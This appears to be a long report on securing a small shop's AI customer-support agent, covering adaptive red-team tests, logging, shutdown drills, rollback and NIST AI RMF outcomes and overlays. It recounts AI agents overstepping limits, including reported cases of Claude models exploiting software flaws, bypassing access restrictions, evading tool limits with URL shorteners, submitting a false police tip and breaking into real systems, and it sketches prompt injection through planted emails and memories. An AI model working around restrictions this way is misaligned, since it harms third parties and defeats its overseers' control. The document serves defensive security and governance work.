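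That model is long out of date, but Kurakin and colleagues still found a gap between old and new attacks with their attack swarm in 2026. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents a working attack on popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that makes an agent doing defensive security work act against its own user. A demonstration like this proves that an attack exists but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

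Release should therefore require an adaptive test. The shop could give a skilled tester, or an attacking agent in a sandbox, a copy of the system and 40 hours to get a forbidden call past the gateway. If the attempt fails, the shop should report "no success in 40 hours by this tester", without a percentage.

### What a log must hold

Suppose the hotel's bookkeeper asks in June why it received $945 for cracked kettles in March, when it should have received $540. The payment service's records show that the money moved, but little about why. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends keeping at least the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls and the queries to any document search. To reconstruct the refund, the shop needs somewhat more:

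| What the log holds | What the shop can find out |
|---|---|
| A time for each step, and one identifier for the whole task | Which email led to the refund |
| The full text the model received, with the source of each part | Whether the spreadsheet contained an instruction |
| Searches, and the notes or documents they returned | Whether a false memory played a part |
| The model version and settings, and hashes of the standing instructions and tool descriptions | Which agent this was, since the team may have changed it since March |
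| The model's output and every tool call, with its arguments | Whether the model asked for $945 or other software changed the amount |
| The gateway's decision, the rule it applied, and what the approver saw | Why the request went through |
| The identity and credential behind each call (but never the secret itself) | Whether the agent or an employee acted |
| The result of each call | Whether the money moved, and when |

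The model's exact output is worth keeping because the same model may respond differently if run again. Any explanation the model gave is also worth keeping, but the model generated that too, and it may not describe what caused the action.

The software around the model should write the log, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to change or delete entries. A tester tries to delete an entry with those credentials, and the attempt must fail. The tester then gives the records of one refund to a colleague who wasn't involved and allows them an hour to explain what happened. If the colleague can't say where the figure of 21 kettles came from, the log is missing something.

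Full logs contain customers' emails and addresses, so they are worth stealing and the shop has to delete them eventually. If the shop deleted them after ninety days, it could not use them to trace damage in late June to a note planted in early March. The shop might keep the full text for six months and only the amounts, times and decisions after that.

### Stopping the agent

An email that tells the agent to stop is just more text for the model to process. Securight's *Incident Response for Agents* treats mechanical shutdown as the only reliable containment. It also recommends revoking the agent's credentials and preventing automatic systems from restarting it. For the shop, a full stop would go like this:

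1. The gateway refuses every call from the agent. This works even if the agent's own program has stopped responding to commands.
2. The authorisation server revokes the agent's credentials and issues no new access tokens. Tokens already issued may work for up to ten minutes, which is why the gateway comes first.
3. An employee turns off automatic restart, because many platforms treat a stopped program as a crash and start it again.
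4. The team copies the agent's memory, settings and recent logs.
5. The team shuts the program down and suspends any agents that share its credentials.
6. Staff cancel queued refunds and scheduled emails, then take over the inbox.

Stopping an agent quickly can conflict with keeping evidence, so Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* sets different levels of response. In a serious case, the team disconnects the agent but leaves it running for investigators. If money or data is still leaving, the team shuts everything down immediately. The shop can usually disconnect its agent first because the agent acts only through the gateway. If the agent has found another way out, the shop needs to shut everything down immediately.

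Deciding to stop an agent can take longer than the technical steps, especially if the person on duty is afraid of stopping the business without good reason. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advises that teams work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost. For the shop, handling 25 refunds by hand at ten minutes each takes about four hours, while leaving a faulty agent running could cost $2,000 a day in refunds alone. The shop can therefore let any employee stop the agent but require a manager to restart it.

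Teams have to practise these procedures. In a drill, a tester replaces the model with a script that requests a one-cent refund every second and ignores every command to stop. The employee on duty gets an alert without being told about the drill beforehand. No refund may succeed more than 60 seconds after the employee presses the stop button, and the agent must still be off an hour later. The team also records the time between the alert and the button press. SANS, which trains security staff, asks whether a team has rehearsed for two or more serious incidents in the same week. That is probably too much for a small team to start with, though an attack may well come when many staff are away.

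### Undoing what the agent did

Stopping the agent doesn't recover money it has already sent, so before release the shop should write down how it would reverse each tool's actions and how long that would take. An employee can cancel an unused voucher in seconds. Recovering a refund sent to the wrong card depends on the bank or the recipient, and nobody can recall an email that revealed a customer's address. Actions that nobody can undo need the strictest limits beforehand. A tester checks that the other actions can be reversed, for example by issuing a voucher, cancelling it and then trying to spend it.

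To return the agent to an earlier version, the team has to restore the model, the standing instructions and the tools together, because old instructions may not suit a newer model. This can fail if the provider has withdrawn the old model, so the team should test the restoration at every release. Restoring the agent won't help if the hostile email is still in the inbox, because the agent will read it again.

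### Anthropic's reports of 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published several accounts of its agents' misbehaviour in 2026. They show how long an incident can go unnoticed, even at a company with far more resources than the shop.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic informed the White House and each agency, and considers the real-world impact minimal.

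PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the cases described in detail arose in ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. If the gateway refuses a refund, the support agent could do the same, for example by issuing a voucher of equal value.

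In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*; both October 2026). The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic had already found more serious incidents that summer, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests:

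| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into a real system. Nobody at Anthropic notices. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic starts to review its own records. |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents, found in about 141,000 transcripts. |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. |
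| 31 August | Anthropic publishes changes to its testing and monitoring. |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January incident and a search of 481 million transcripts. |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports the four kinds of unintended action. |

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic later scanned all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further incidents of similar severity. A network gateway that recorded every outside connection would have made the runs with internet access much easier to identify.

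The incidents that Anthropic reported in July began when an outside partner misconfigured the test environment and left an internet connection open, although the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the configuration as its only layer of defence and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It also identifies two faults in the models. They may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

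By the end of August, Anthropic had added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to check the sandbox before every evaluation and to confirm that each task is possible, since agents often look for another route when a task is impossible. Partners should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false.

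In October, Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm the security and monitoring measures. It also thinks clearer limits in the tasks might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic combines clearer instructions with training and classifiers.

The shop can copy the cheaper measures, such as giving the agent a "pass to staff" tool as a permitted option when it can't complete a task. To test this, the shop switches off the payment service and submits a valid refund request. The agent must pass the case to staff without trying to use vouchers or another customer's order.

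### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October, a week after Anthropic's report, NIST, NSA and CISA issued their ten practices. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say they may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the shop.

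| Stage | Practice | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limited credentials, a list of permitted network addresses, and instructions that state the limits |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Severity levels, shutdown drills, and an address where outsiders can report harm |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Alerts for repeated refusals at the gateway |
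| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | A fake incident each month, to check that the alert arrives |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | A copy of the log and memory before anyone cleans up |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The stop at the gateway |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A fix and a repeat of the release test before restarting |
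| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | A call to the customer whose address the agent revealed |
| Report | 9. Notify government | A list, made in advance, of the authorities to contact |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | A short account that other shops can use |

Few of these are requirements that a tester could mark as met or unmet. "Build mechanisms to rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" becomes testable only when the shop sets its 60-second limit. Limiting network access to an approved list is closer to testable as written, because a tester can try an address that isn't on the list.

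Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. It also calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. The warning about AI monitors is sensible but hard for a large developer to follow. Johnson also reports that the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is so much data. A person who spent one minute on each of Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts would need about 77 working years. The shop handles only 25 refunds a day, so an employee can read a few complete logs every week.

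The practices also fill a gap in SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explains that its working definition fits cases in which an AI system is the victim or target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. Nelson gave the talk at NIST's May workshop on incidents. An abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop argues that every phase of the traditional response needs rethinking for AI. NIST's workshop report lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work, along with evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users.

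### Harm to third parties

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Practice 8 does concern affected parties, and practice 2 includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But most of the ten practices concern what the operator does with its own systems, and a victim may not know whose agent caused the damage or where to report it.

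Anthropic's January incident supports the criticism. Anthropic has notified everyone affected, but it could not do so until it found the incident in August. For about seven months, the affected organisation could have learned of the access only from its own records. The operator also holds the transcripts that would show what the agent did. The law firm Bristows adds in its *Spotlight on Agentic AI* that it can be difficult even to establish what happened when several suppliers provide parts of the system. It advises organisations to plan in advance how they will notify affected third parties.

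The shop could cause an incident or be harmed by one. If its agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop has to tell the first customer and needs a log that identifies everyone affected. If a supplier's test agent breaks into the shop, the staff need to know whom to call, what records to request and what they owe their own customers. SANS includes all three in its readiness questions. The shop can test its reporting channel by having a friend outside the business report on a Saturday night that its agent is sending strange emails. Someone with the authority to stop the agent should see the message within an hour.

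## What the NIST framework asks and how specific NIST's other documents are

Before signing a contract for thousands of kettles, a hotel chain might ask the shop whether its support agent "follows the NIST AI RMF". The shop can show its refund cap, its logs and the record of its last shutdown drill, but not a passed NIST test, because the framework has none. The framework describes what an organisation should have achieved, and the organisation has to work out how. NIST has published or drafted several more detailed documents, but its control overlays for agents, which would probably help an agent developer most, were still missing from its project page in October 2026.

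### The structure of AI RMF 1.0

NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, after a public request for information and several drafts and workshops. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's main page, describes the framework as intended for voluntary use. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so the shop's answer to the chain would be its own statement, and the chain would have to decide how far to believe it.

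Under the framework, an AI system has to do well in seven respects before people can trust it:

- It does its job correctly and consistently.
- It doesn't endanger people.
- It withstands attacks and recovers from faults, which NIST calls "secure and resilient".
- Someone answers for it and is open about how it works.
- People can understand how it reaches its results and what they mean.
- It protects personal information.
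- It treats people fairly, and its developers keep harmful bias in check.

Most of the OWASP agent list belongs under "secure and resilient", so the chain's question covers more than the list does. If the agent turned down refund requests more often when customers wrote poor English, the shop's security tests would all pass, because nobody had attacked the agent and no tool had exceeded its permissions. Under the framework, the shop would still have a fairness problem to find and deal with.

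NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the Core, the main part of the framework. The Core's outcomes are divided unevenly among the four functions.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 |
| Map | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 19 | 72 |

The MEASURE 2 category has 13 subcategories because it covers the characteristics of trustworthy AI roughly one at a time. Security and resilience share one subcategory, MEASURE 2.7. A team could spend months on everything in chapter 9 of AISVS and have evidence for only a handful of the framework's 72 outcomes.

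### What four subcategories leave open

The table below lists one subcategory from each function, shortened from the wording reproduced in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025).

| Subcategory | Outcome, in short | What the shop still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risks are documented and clear | Who may raise the $200 limit, and whom the night staff should call |
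| MAP 1.5 | "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" | How much it can afford to lose in a day, and how to weigh a leaked address against lost money |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Methods for measuring the risks are selected, starting with the most significant, and unmeasured risks are documented | Whether to count successful attacks or dollars lost, and which result blocks a release |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and responsibilities exist for overriding or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use | Where the stop control sits, how fast it must work and who may use it |

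These outcomes are specific enough that a shop with no stop control plainly fails MANAGE 2.4, but they allow very different levels of protection. The shop meets MAP 1.5 equally well whether it documents that it will accept losses of $2,000 or $50,000 a day. A stop control that takes six hours to work still counts as a mechanism under MANAGE 2.4.

MEASURE 1.1 is the most demanding of the four for an agent developer, mainly because its second half calls for a record of what can't be measured. The shop can measure how many of 300 hostile emails succeed, but not how often an attacker it has never encountered will succeed. Recording that gap is more honest than leaving it out of the test report.

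### Why NIST states outcomes

NIST chose this style deliberately. In *Appendix D*, NIST says the framework should apply to any AI technology and offer a catalogue of outcomes and approaches instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements". A cap on refunds would be irrelevant to a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays. Detailed rules also go out of date. NIST finished version 1.0 about two months after the release of ChatGPT, when few businesses had agents that could spend money. A rule written then about what chatbots may say would be of little use to the shop now, but the outcome in MANAGE 2.4 still applies to its agent.

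NIST also says that the actions in the framework's Core "do not constitute a checklist" and don't have to happen in a fixed order. In the first draft, NIST also said that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system, according to a copy with review comments from the consultancy Avanade.

Engineers have complained about the result. *AAGATE* (2025), which proposes a platform for governing agents, credits the framework with the "what" and "why" of AI governance but finds a significant gap between its principles and day-to-day engineering. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) argues more specifically that frameworks of this kind don't define how a delegation of authority, an action and an audit record should fit together while the system is running. In the hotel example, this means the framework doesn't specify whether the gateway should compare the employee's approval with the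 tool call before issuing the $540 refund, or whether reviewing the log on Monday is enough.

Both papers promote an architecture that would fill the gap, so they may overstate its size. But the gap is real, because a programmer can't implement a statement such as "risk tolerances are documented".

Outcomes seem partly auditable, despite the related complaint that nobody can audit them. An auditor can check whether the shop wrote down a tolerance, whether a named person approved it and whether the refund cap matches it. But the framework gives the auditor little basis for objecting that the tolerance is far too high. Barrett and colleagues quote one of the framework's firmest passages, which recommends that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring. In less extreme cases, each organisation decides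 for itself which risks are unacceptable.

NIST's reasons justify a general framework, but they don't justify relying on it alone. The shop also needs guidance between "mechanisms are in place" and a 60-second limit on a stop button. It can write that guidance itself or take it from a more specific document.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of legal frameworks, points out that AI RMF 1.0 doesn't define agentic AI separately but covers it under a general definition of AI systems, which "operate with varying levels of autonomy". The paper also says the framework "regulates" agents, which is too strong for a voluntary document. NIST, NSA and CISA do define agents in their October 2026 practices, in terms that easily fit the shop's. But that definition doesn't add any outcomes about memory, tool calls or delegation, and none of the 72 outcomes in version 1.0 mentions these by name.

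### The draft of version 2.0

NIST put a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 out for comment in December 2026. Its diagram keeps the four functions, so a company that has organised its work under them can probably keep its headings. It is unclear from the diagram and NIST's one-sentence summary whether the draft covers agents separately, so an agent developer should check the text for that first.

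NIST is revising the framework partly for political reasons. *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) now notes at the top of its web edition that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In version 1.0, the category GOVERN 3 is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST could rewrite that category, or delete it and either renumber the later ones or leave a gap. None of these changes would affect how the shop limits a refund, but renumbering could break every spreadsheet that refers to GOVERN 4, 5 or 6.

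The shop can avoid most of the trouble by writing "AI RMF 1.0, MANAGE 2.4" in its records instead of "MANAGE 2.4". OWASP likewise advises including the version number when citing AISVS. The draft doesn't change the shop's obligations under a contract that requires version 1.0. Since the draft is out for comment and may still change, there is little point in rebuilding a compliance programme around it yet. A developer who wants outcomes on tool calls or memory would do better to send NIST a comment asking for them.

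### From the Playbook to the taxonomy of attacks

NIST's other documents vary in how much they add, and the more detailed ones aren't always more useful to a developer. The planted email is a convenient example for comparing them.

| Document | Stage | What it offers against a planted email |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF Playbook | Published | Suggested actions on security in general |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Published July 2024 | The name of the risk, and a suggestion to test for it |
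| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | A place for the risk in an existing security programme |
| Secure-development practices (SP 800-218A) | Published July 2024 | Good practices, mostly for whoever builds the model |
| Taxonomy of attacks (SP 2400-102e2026) | Draft, November 2026 | Precise terms for the attack, and known mitigations |
| Control overlays for agents (SP 800-53) | None listed in October 2026 | Selected controls, with values filled in |

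**The Playbook**, the framework's companion, explains the outcome for each subcategory and suggests actions, questions to document and further reading. Teams can use only the parts they need. The suggestions help with a subcategory like GOVERN 2.1, where most organisations face similar problems. They help less with an agent's tools, because they also have to suit organisations such as hospitals.

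**The Generative AI Profile** applies the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. A NIST profile adapts a general framework to one technology, sector or purpose. This one, published on 26 July 2024, describes twelve categories of risk and suggests more than 200 actions linked to the framework's subcategories. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), which compares security frameworks, says the profile treats direct and indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of training data as security risks. The profile also covers supply chains. Some of its terms differ from OWASP's. If the agent invents a returns policy, the profile calls this "confabulation", while OWASP lists it under misinformation.

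One of the profile's actions is to test how well a system withstands threats such as prompt injection by red-teaming, in which friendly testers deliberately attack it. This is much closer to engineering than anything in the Core, but it doesn't specify how many attacks to try, whether the testers may adapt to the defences, or what result is good enough. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* calls this a gap between "governance obligations and technical controls". It also notes that the profile leaves out infrastructure, such as container isolation. The profile would therefore give the shop little help if the code that counts the hotel's cracked kettles escaped its sandbox.

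In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for another planned profile, which will cover critical infrastructure. The profile could matter to a power company that uses an agent in its control room, but it would hardly matter to a shop.

**The Cyber AI Profile** adapts the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general guide to managing security risks, and NIST organises it by that framework's outcomes rather than those in the AI RMF. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* dates the preliminary draft to 16 December 2025 and describes three focus areas that NIST applies to the existing outcomes: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first is directly about the shop's agent, but the third is also relevant because attackers can use AI to write their emails. NIST planned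 a fuller public draft for 2026, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

This arrangement makes sense for a bank whose security team already works with the Cybersecurity Framework, because the team can add the agent to its existing reviews. A small developer who has never used that framework would first have to do a lot of reading to learn a second set of functions, categories and subcategories, which also describe outcomes.

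**SP 800-218A** covers secure software development for generative AI and dual-use foundation models (powerful general models with both civilian and dangerous uses). According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, SP 800-218A identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for securing them. It is therefore mainly for companies that train models, whereas the shop rents its model and has no weights to protect.

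The shop can still use the underlying document, SP 800-218, on its own software and as a source of questions for suppliers. NIST (2025) released a draft update in December 2025 and recommends the document to buyers as a common vocabulary for talking to suppliers. For example, the shop might ask the company behind its parcel-tracking tool how it handles a reported vulnerability and how it looks for the cause, so that the same flaw doesn't return.

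**The draft taxonomy** of November 2026 goes into the most detail about attacks. NIST sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A new index covers attacks on agents, so other documents can refer to each one precisely. With these terms, the shop could tell the hotel chain "we tried indirect prompt injection by an attacker who didn't know our defences", which is much more informative than "we tested security". But the taxonomy is a reference work. It discusses mitigations but doesn't require any of them, and it leaves the choice to the reader.

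### How a control overlay is built

A control overlay could come much closer to a requirement. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a bulletin from August 2025, defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance. Overlays draw on SP 800-53, which has more than a thousand controls and enhancements.

NIST describes four operations, all of which can be shown with one existing control, AU-11, on keeping audit records. The overlay below is an invented example for the shop, since NIST hasn't written one.

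1. **Select the control.** AU-11 requires an organisation to retain its audit records for a period that the organisation defines, so that it can investigate incidents later. An agent that moves money needs this, so the overlay includes it.
2. **Modify it.** Ordinary audit records might show only that a payment happened. The overlay extends AU-11 to the text the model received, its output and every tool call.
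3. **Add guidance.** A note warns that a short retention period may destroy the evidence of a planted memory.
4. **Set the parameter.** The overlay replaces "a period that the organisation defines" with a value, such as six months.

A tester can check the result by asking for the full record of a refund from five months ago. A companion publication, SP 800-53A, contains procedures for assessing each control, which the tester can use as a starting point.

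Step 4 matters most, but an overlay could fall short there. If NIST leaves the value for each organisation to fill in, the shop will have to choose its own number, as it did for the rotation schedule in AISVS. If NIST sets six months for everyone, that will be far too short for some organisations, while others will store customers' emails for longer than they should. A range or a default with reasons would probably serve most people better than either.

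NIST proposes overlays for five uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that screens CVs or credit applications
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The support agent alone would fall under the single-agent overlay. Once the shop adds agents for stock, purchasing and mailing, it would need the multi-agent overlay, which covers agents that NIST describes as working together and coordinating their actions.

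Neither of these two appeared on the project page that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, more than a year after the concept paper. The page listed that paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, dated January 2026, which NIST circulated to prepare for a first public draft. Starting with predictive AI is understandable, since banks and employers have used it for years and its risks are better known. But a developer who needs agent controls now has to adapt SP 800-53 on their own or use AISVS, which has reached version 1.0.

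The overlays also have a narrower purpose than the framework. NIST intends them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They might stop an attacker from changing a refund, but they aren't meant to check whether the agent is fair to customers with poor English.

### What respondents asked NIST for

In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its request had five parts: threats, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, ways to limit and monitor the environment it works in, and research and policy. More than 80 substantive replies arrived in March. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises them for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank.

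The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing documents instead of writing a new framework. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology were among those who wanted profiles or overlays for agents added to the AI RMF, SP 800-53 and related documents. NIST had asked whether those documents needed extensions for agents, which partly explains the answer. Still, companies that have spent years on SP 800-53 have an interest in keeping it, and it's hard to see what a separate framework would do better.

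Respondents were more specific about prompt injection. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all argued for at least one layer of deterministic enforcement outside the model. The payment service's limit on refunds is one such layer. Boston Consulting Group similarly argued that the security question shifts from what a model can generate to what a system may execute. This agreement deserves more weight than most in the filings because it fits the evidence that adaptive attackers get past defences inside the model.

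Other requests would affect particular parts of the shop's design:

- **Isolation.** Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, wants virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. NIST's August advice on agents that people run on their own computers favours containers, so this disagreement isn't settled.
- **Human approval.** Several companies want it to depend on the stakes. Docusign's example of what can go wrong is an agent that renews a $1 million contract with no checkpoint.
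- **Incidents.** Anthropic and Microsoft both object that existing definitions don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it was supposed to have. Nelson described much the same gap at NIST's workshop in May.
- **Identity.** A large group wants each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, and some of its members are promoting their own designs as the basis.

Researchers at Princeton asked for ways to evaluate reliability, and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. At 25 refunds a day, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time makes a mistake about every 40 days on average. At 99.999%, it makes one about every 4,000 days, or eleven years. The shop can accept a mistake every 40 days if each one costs at most $200, but a dam operator might not be able to accept either rate.

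Many trade associations asked for guidance that is voluntary and "non-prescriptive", the word NIST uses for the AI RMF. That is in tension with the requests for enforcement layers and agent overlays, which are useful only if they prescribe something. A document can partly satisfy both by specifying what to build while leaving companies free to ignore it, as AISVS does.

Wallsten and Lam doubt that such freedom will last. They argue that a published NIST standard is likely to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and to enter government purchasing rules and insurers' criteria. They also worry about competition, because if NIST adopts one company's design for agent identity, every other company has to build to it. By their reading, only ACT, an association of app developers, directly raised the effect on small firms. ACT warned that guidance based on the capacity of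 the largest companies could lock small developers out. A company with two engineers might be unable to implement an overlay with 150 controls, even if Amazon could do so routinely.

The filings show what organisations want but are poor evidence of what works. Identity companies asked for identity standards, and companies that sell monitoring asked for monitoring. They may well be right, but the number of filings that ask for a measure doesn't show whether it works.

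### Profiles from outside NIST

Other organisations have begun to write guidance that is closer to a set of requirements than the framework is. One of the more developed examples is the profile by Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, which gives guidance under the framework's own subcategories and marks some of them as minimum expectations. It is mainly for developers of large general-purpose models, and version 1.1 lists agentic AI as a subject for future editions.

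Even so, its advice on GOVERN 2.1 suits agents well. Each organisation should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has the information or ability to act, or has substantially more of either than others in the supply chain. The shop knows its refund policy and controls the payment credential, so it should be responsible for the refund cap. The model's provider knows what went into training, so it should deal with tampered data. The tool supplier should be responsible for changes to its own code. If a contract left all three tasks to "the AI vendor", the shop wouldn't know which company to contact after a $945 refund went out.

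*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, written specifically for agents, from GovTech Singapore and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The framework traces risk to an agent's components, design and capabilities, then connects each source of risk to particular harms and each harm to technical controls. For the shop, the model is a component, the way the support agent passes cases to the stock agent is part of the design, and issuing refunds is a capability. A developer can start from a list of what the agent can do, which most teams can write in an afternoon, while starting from MAP 1.5 requires agreement on the company's risk tolerance, which may take longer.

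*AAGATE* comes closest to working software. It keeps the framework's four functions and assigns methods and components to them. For Map, it uses MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance method for identifying threats to agents layer by layer, and it routes all of an agent's actions on the outside world through a single chokepoint. For Manage, it adds continuous monitoring and ways to contain an agent, based on the Alliance's guide to red-teaming. The shop's gateway is a small version of the same chokepoint. A team that adopted the whole platform would get answers to many of the questions the framework leaves open, but it would have to accept the platform's choices.

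Some evidence suggests that experts consider these efforts incomplete. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do next. Developing a risk-management framework for agentic AI came tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. Permission frameworks for agents, which would make an agent's access granular and open to audit, came third for importance. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell related services, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether those interests had influenced the recommendations. Even so, the higher rank for permissions is plausible, because a team can limit a credential this week without waiting for an agreed framework.

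## Turning Govern, Map, Measure and Manage into requirements

Even before NIST publishes any overlay for agents, the shop can give the hotel chain a useful answer by working out what each outcome in AI RMF 1.0 would mean for the support agent. Some outcomes become requirements that a tester can check in an afternoon, while others remain decisions for a person. The framework gives little guidance on some of the agent's risks, so the shop has to start from other documents for those.

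### From an outcome to a requirement

NIST expects organisations to have requirements. MAP 1.6 is about eliciting them, and NIST gives the example "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". A programmer couldn't build that as written and a tester couldn't check it. GOVERN 1.6, the outcome on keeping an inventory, shows how to get further in six steps:

1. Copy the exact wording, with the version. In AI RMF 1.0, GOVERN 1.6 calls for mechanisms "to inventory AI systems", with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities.
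2. Name the property of the system that the outcome implies. An inventory is reliable only if an agent can't run without appearing in it.
3. Write the requirement. The shop's deployment software rejects any agent that has no current entry in the register, and the authorisation server issues it no credentials. The second half is for agents that never go through deployment, such as a script on an employee's laptop.
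4. Assign an owner. The engineer who runs deployments is responsible for the check, and each entry names the person responsible for that agent.
5. Choose a test and a threshold. A tester tries to deploy an unregistered agent, tries again with an agent whose entry has expired, and requests a credential from a laptop. All three attempts must fail, and a registered agent must deploy. The threshold is zero failures because ordinary software makes the decision and should make the same one every time.
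6. Keep the evidence, which here is a dated log of the four attempts and the register's history of changes.

The AISVS requirements didn't name an owner, but NIST's outcomes often concern who does something, so requirements based on them need to name one. The owner shouldn't be the only tester, because MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments to include independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers. On a team of two engineers, each can test the other's work.

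The shop can pass the test without achieving everything in GOVERN 1.6. GOVERN 1.6 covers all AI systems, not only agents, so the inventory should also list the spam filter and the product recommendations that the shop buys from a supplier, neither of which goes through its deployment software. To meet the part about resources, somebody must also have time to keep the inventory up to date. The shop should note beside the requirement that the test doesn't cover these points, because "GOVERN 1.6: passed" would overstate to the hotel chain what the shop has achieved.

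The *AI Governance Playbook* from the consultancy RockCyber turns the same outcome into a task with an owner and a "done when" condition. The owner has finished when one register covers every AI system in use, including AI embedded in other products, and has been refreshed within the past three months. Each entry lists the business owner, the data, the vendor and the decision the system influences. An auditor can check all of this, and the register would include the spam filter. But an agent that somebody starts the day after a refresh could run for nearly three months before anyone lists it. The shop would do well to use both versions.

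A register is also useful in an emergency. myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-1.6*, a reference page, suggests that the register may hold system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and contact details. An employee who finds an unfamiliar agent sending emails at midnight needs the contact details most.

The four functions differ in how often a team has to do this work. Govern applies throughout an organisation's risk management, while NIST allows the other three to apply to particular systems. The shop can therefore build the register check once for all its agents. But it needs a new approval rule when it adds a purchasing agent, because the $200 limit for refunds may not suit wholesale orders.

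### Five requirements for the support agent

The same steps give the following results for five subcategories. The controls were described earlier, and all the numbers are the shop's own.

| AI RMF 1.0 | Property of the system | Requirement | Owner | Test and threshold | Evidence |
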